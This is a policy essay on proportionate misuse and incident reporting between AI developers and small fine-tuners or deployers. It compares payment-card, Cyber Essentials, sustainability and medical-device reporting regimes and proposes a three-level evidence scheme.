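Draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute suggested that developers ask the companies distributing their models to watch for misuse and share what they find. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in its *Comments on the Request for Comments* (2024) that monitoring by developers, and reporting back to them, may often not be feasible.

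BSA points out that many software companies can't look at their customers' data because their contracts and privacy policies forbid it. Several companies may also stand between the developer and the final deployer, leaving the two with no direct way to communicate. BSA adds that overlapping duties to report incidents particularly burden start-ups and small companies.

These limits don't rule out reporting by deployers. BSA itself says that deployers may be best placed to monitor misuse, because they know how people use the system. Its template for sharing information along the supply chain includes a contact for reporting concerns about the model and, where a company has changed the model's weights, a summary of the changes and the training data. Companies using the template send this information to their customers, but a fine-tuner that has written the summary could also send it to the developer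 in minutes.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. It argues that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain because developers can't observe what happens with open-weight models. It also calls for infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting, which would meet part of BSA's concern about small companies, but it doesn't estimate how much the cost would fall.

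Confidentiality is harder to get around. A deployer that can't read its customers' conversations can't report what is in them, though it may be able to run a classifier or pass on complaints. The developer should ask such a deployer only for what its contracts allow and record the rest as unavailable.

### Relief under the AI Act

The AI Act already makes some allowances for small companies. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), Article 62 gives them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under official supervision. It also provides for training and for channels through which they can get answers from national authorities. The Commission has set up a service desk and is to supply standard templates. That description predates the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, which amended parts of the Act. *An Empirical Study and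 Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small companies often lack the legal expertise to interpret such rules, and describes free or cheap online tools that help them find out which duties apply.

Small companies also face lower maximum fines. For the most serious violations, the maximum for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies it is whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €70,000.

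All this concerns a company's dealings with the authorities and doesn't limit what a developer can demand in a contract. Fields where large organisations have long depended on information from small ones are a better guide to what a developer can fairly ask.

### Payment cards: less to prove if you handle less

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require every business that accepts their cards to follow the same security standard, PCI DSS, but the proof they require depends on the business's size. Under Visa's rules, a merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a full annual assessment, usually by an outside assessor. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and many also need a quarterly scan of their internet-facing systems by an approved firm. If a small merchant has a breach, the card companies can require the same proof from it as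 from the largest merchants.

The length of the questionnaire depends on how the merchant handles card data. A merchant that leaves all card data to an approved payment company answers a few dozen questions, while one that stores card numbers itself answers more than 200.

The evidence that this protects customers is weak. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later attackers began stealing roughly 40 million card numbers from it. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported in 2020 that only about 28% of the organisations it examined were still fully compliant when checked between annual assessments. These were mostly companies with outside assessors, so we can learn little from the figure about how honestly small shops fill in their questionnaires.

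Still, one useful idea from the questionnaires is that the easiest way to reduce a small company's paperwork is to give the difficult task to a specialist. If a hosting firm or the developer's own software keeps the logs, the pharmacy company has far fewer questions to answer about logging.

### Cyber Essentials: the same controls, with or without a test

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It requires five basic protections, including firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who can use which accounts. For the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. The smallest companies pay a few hundred pounds. Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same protections, but an assessor also tests a sample of the company's devices.

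The government cites insurance data showing 92% fewer claims from organisations with these controls. Companies that seek a certificate probably take more care anyway, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. The figure also doesn't show how much the test adds to the questionnaire.

Only a few per cent of British businesses hold a certificate, although the government requires one for some contracts and many small certificate holders get free cyber insurance.

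### Sustainability reports: a limit on questions

Large companies in the EU have to report on sustainability in their supply chains, so they send their suppliers questionnaires. A small supplier with twenty large customers may get twenty different forms. Under amendments adopted in 2026, a supplier with up to 1,000 employees can refuse to give a reporting company more information than a voluntary standard for smaller businesses covers. The version the Commission recommended in 2025 has a basic part with 11 disclosures.

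The limit is too new for anyone to know how well it works. It should save suppliers time, especially if one set of answers satisfies every customer, but it doesn't make those answers more accurate.

A similar limit would help a company that fine-tunes models from three developers and would otherwise fill in three different forms. But a fixed list could leave out a question that turns out to matter, so each developer should keep its routine requests within the list and be able to ask further questions about a particular incident.

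### Medical devices: the manufacturer completes the report

American medical device rules are the closest match because they divide the work between the organisation that sees the harm and the one that understands the product. A hospital has ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. It must supply what it reasonably knows but doesn't have to investigate further.

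Under 21 CFR 803.50, the manufacturer must obtain any information missing from the hospital's report, investigate each event and evaluate its cause. It normally has 30 days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If its report is still incomplete, it must explain why and describe what it did to get the missing information.

This rule can improve only the reports that hospitals send. After inspecting 17 hospitals, the FDA said in 2016 that some had not submitted required reports of deaths or serious injuries, and that some lacked adequate reporting procedures.

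In the AI equivalent, the pharmacy company would report what its staff saw on 14 September, and the developer would run the 200 tries, look for duplicates and work out the cause. The company would have to answer questions but wouldn't need to know why the model behaved as it did.

### Asking for less doesn't make a claim more reliable

These four arrangements reduce the burden on small organisations, but that alone doesn't make the organisations' reports more credible. Cyber Essentials separates burden from credibility most clearly, because a customer can tell from the certificate's name whether anyone tested the devices.

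A good result from a deployer's own safety test is much weaker evidence of safety than a pass when the developer reruns the test. This is still true if the developer excuses small companies from the rerun. The developer can pay for the rerun itself, or accept the company's result and label it unconfirmed. It shouldn't label the result confirmed because the company is small and did its best.

If the developer has rerun the pharmacy company's test and matched the hashes, that result deserves as much trust as a bank's result backed by the same evidence.

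### A scheme with three levels

A proportionate scheme can combine these ideas. The developer supplies four tools:

- a reporting form that fills itself in from the record of the conversation
- logging software that records the right details by default and sends the developer a hash each night
- a hosted test harness, which runs a standard set of safety tests on the sender's model
- signed receipts, which show what the sender submitted and when.

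The sender keeps its records for an agreed period, answers questions and allows a random check. It doesn't have to find causes, estimate rates or write cryptographic software.

The level depends on the risk. The hours in the table are invented to illustrate the scheme and would need testing with real companies. The developer's hours are averages per sender from the earlier 500-hour budget and exclude time spent assessing misuse reports.

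| Level | Evidence asked | Sender's hours per quarter | Developer's hours per quarter | What moves a sender up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A named contact, the model version, reports of serious misuse, default logging, consent to a random check | 2 | 0.4 | Fine-tuning, a sensitive field such as health, a model that can act through tools, or a contradicted record |
| Standard | All of the above, a hash of every release, a quarterly run in the hosted harness, a sample of log entries if selected | 10 | 2 | Weakened safeguards, a dangerous field, a large share of the pooled data, or a serious incident |
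| Full | All of the above, a rerun of every release with unseen prompts, a log sample every quarter, a yearly outside review | 40 | 10, plus the outside review | There is no higher level; if the evidence is still inadequate, the developer limits or ends its support |

A sender could move back down after four quarters without a problem. At every level, it would report misuse when it happened, with no quota to fill.

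### What this would mean for the pharmacy company

The pharmacy company belongs at the standard level, because it fine-tunes its model and works in health. Suppose it continues to send about twelve misuse reports a year. Its time might break down like this:

| Task | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|
| Installing the logging software and connecting a test copy to the harness | 18 |
| Twelve misuse reports, at 40 minutes each | 8 |
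| Four test runs, including reading the failed answers | 12 |
| Recording releases and answering questions | 12 |
| One random check, including redacting 80 chats | 6 |
| Total | 56 |

That is seven working days in the first year and fewer than five in later years, because the 18 hours of installation aren't repeated. An employee who works 1,700 hours a year would spend about 3% of their time on this at first and 2% after that. A company of twelve can probably manage that much work, though it would be a noticeable burden.

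In the forged letter example, an employee with these tools sees the conversation and clicks a button beside it. The software copies the time, the eleven messages, the system prompt, the hash of the weights and the sampling settings into a report. The employee adds that the user claimed to be a nurse, checks that the software has removed any names, and sends the report. The company's original report lacked only the sampling settings, so including them raises its completeness score from 0.7 to 1.

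The developer returns a signed receipt with the time and the report's hash. If the two later disagree about whether the company warned the developer, the company can produce the receipt.

The developer still can't confirm that a user asked for the letter on 14 September. But it can now test the right model with the right settings, so it is much less likely to waste time on a failed reproduction.

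Sharing the tools also saves work overall. If each of the 80 medium-risk senders in the earlier budget spent 150 hours building its own logging and testing software, that would take 12,000 hours. Suppose the developer instead builds both once in 2,000 hours and spends five hours helping each sender install them, for 2,400 hours in all. If each sender also spends 18 hours on installation, that adds 1,440 hours and brings the total to 3,840. These numbers are guesses, but sharing would still take less work even if they were far off.

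Reading misuse reports would take the developer far more time than the checks. The pharmacy company's yearly check takes eight hours, while its twelve reports would take between 18 and 144 hours if they needed as much work as security reports do at curl. A form that supplies the model version and settings could save much of that time, so the developer would also benefit from building one.

### Who pays, and what that changes

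When the developer pays for testing, a sender also has less reason to invent results. In the earlier example, inventing a table of test results saved a company $10,000, so the developer had to audit more than 62.5% of companies with only $20,000 to lose. If the hosted harness is free, inventing the table might save only $1,000 of staff time, and the necessary audit rate falls to

1,000 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000) = 6.25%

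The developer already checks 25% of its medium-risk senders every three months. Free testing can therefore deter companies that audits alone couldn't.

But the developer has its own interest in good results, and paying for a check may let it influence the outcome. A possible remedy is to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with these changes in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

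The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also involved physical measurements, which an inspector can repeat more easily than a review of chat logs. Still, developers could pay into a common fund and let an industry body assign the assessors.

### Hosts and shared assessors

One assessor can serve many small companies if they use the same software. If 40 deployers build their assistants on one hosted platform, separate eight-hour checks would take 320 hours. An assessor who spent 40 hours on the platform's logging and two hours on each deployer's own settings would need 120. The hosting firm could also run the logging software and sign the nightly hashes for all 40, as a payment company handles card data for thousands of shops.

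The assessors would need a common set of criteria. Gao and colleagues suggest a light, automated certificate with several tiers, based on a checklist that changes with the technology. They also mention UL 3115, a new outline for assessing the safety of AI products, including customer-service applications built on language models. A certificate like this might save the pharmacy company from answering the same questions for its developer, insurer and every pharmacy chain it serves.

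When deployers share an assessor, one mistake by the assessor can affect all of them. If the 40-hour review misses a fault in the platform's logging, 40 deployers will be certified despite having that fault. Some of the hours saved should go towards a second review by someone else.

### A small company can pose a large risk

One objection is that a scheme designed to spare small companies will be too easy on the most dangerous ones, because a team of three can remove a model's safeguards as thoroughly as a large company can. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists size as a possible criterion for regulating companies that modify other companies' models, but calls it "not a good proxy for risk".

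They propose asking instead whether the original model is powerful enough to be regulated, and then whether the company has knowingly altered the safeguards significantly. A company would also be covered if it had other reasons to think its changes created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large gain in dangerous abilities. Their paper compares this with aviation, where a minor change to an aircraft needs little review but a major one needs new approval.

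Which of the three levels applies depends on how the model is changed and used. A bank with 50,000 employees that uses an unchanged model to sort invoices can stay at the basic level, while three people who fine-tune a model to plan chemical experiments start at the full level. An organization's size affects only how much of the work the developer does for it. If a small team still can't produce the evidence with that help, it may be fair to conclude that it shouldn't run the system.

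Fine-tuning often weakens safeguards by accident, so a company may not know that it has crossed the threshold. It would find out by testing its model in the harness every quarter. If the pharmacy assistant's refusal rate fell from 97% to 60% after retraining, the company could no longer claim ignorance, and the developer could move it up a level until it fixed the problem.

### Dependence and exposed customers

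The developer's tools also give the developer more power. Williams and colleagues warn that making developers responsible for what others do with their models could entrench those developers and encourage widespread surveillance. A pharmacy company whose logs, tests and certificates all depend on one developer would find it hard to switch to another, and the developer could use the logs to compete with the company.

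Good design can reduce these risks. The logging software can be open source, use a shared format, keep conversations on the company's servers and send out only hashes each night. The harness uses test prompts, so it needs no customer data. The developer would then see no real conversations in a quarter without an incident or a random check. For the random check, an assessor bound by confidentiality could read the 80 chats at the company's office. The contract should forbid the developer from using any of this material to compete.

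Shared tools also create a technical problem that contracts can't solve. If the developer's logging software left out about 9% of tool calls, as the coding harness in the earlier experiment did, every sender's log would have the same gap, so comparing senders wouldn't reveal it. The developer should accept logs from other software that records the same fields, and regularly compare them with logs from its own.

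### Private users of open weights

A company that downloads the weights and never contacts the developer can ignore the scheme. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties they consider for developers would be impractical with open models. Someone who wants to misuse a model won't install the logging software.

The developer can still offer honest companies free testing, early warning of known faults and quick help after an incident to encourage them to join. But the low take-up of Cyber Essentials suggests that modest rewards alone won't persuade most companies. Customers may have more influence. If the large pharmacy chains bought only from suppliers at the standard level, the pharmacy company would join within weeks.

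Companies that join are probably more careful than those that don't, so the developer also shouldn't assume that their rate of harmful conversations is typical. Suppose 200 companies run the model and have equal numbers of conversations. Harmful conversations make up 0.5% of the total at the 50 companies that join and 1.5% at the other 150. The overall rate is 1.25%, but the developer sees only the 0.5%. Checking the 50 companies' records more thoroughly wouldn't narrow that gap. The developer should publish the figure as the rate among participating companies, and say that it doesn't know how many other companies there are.
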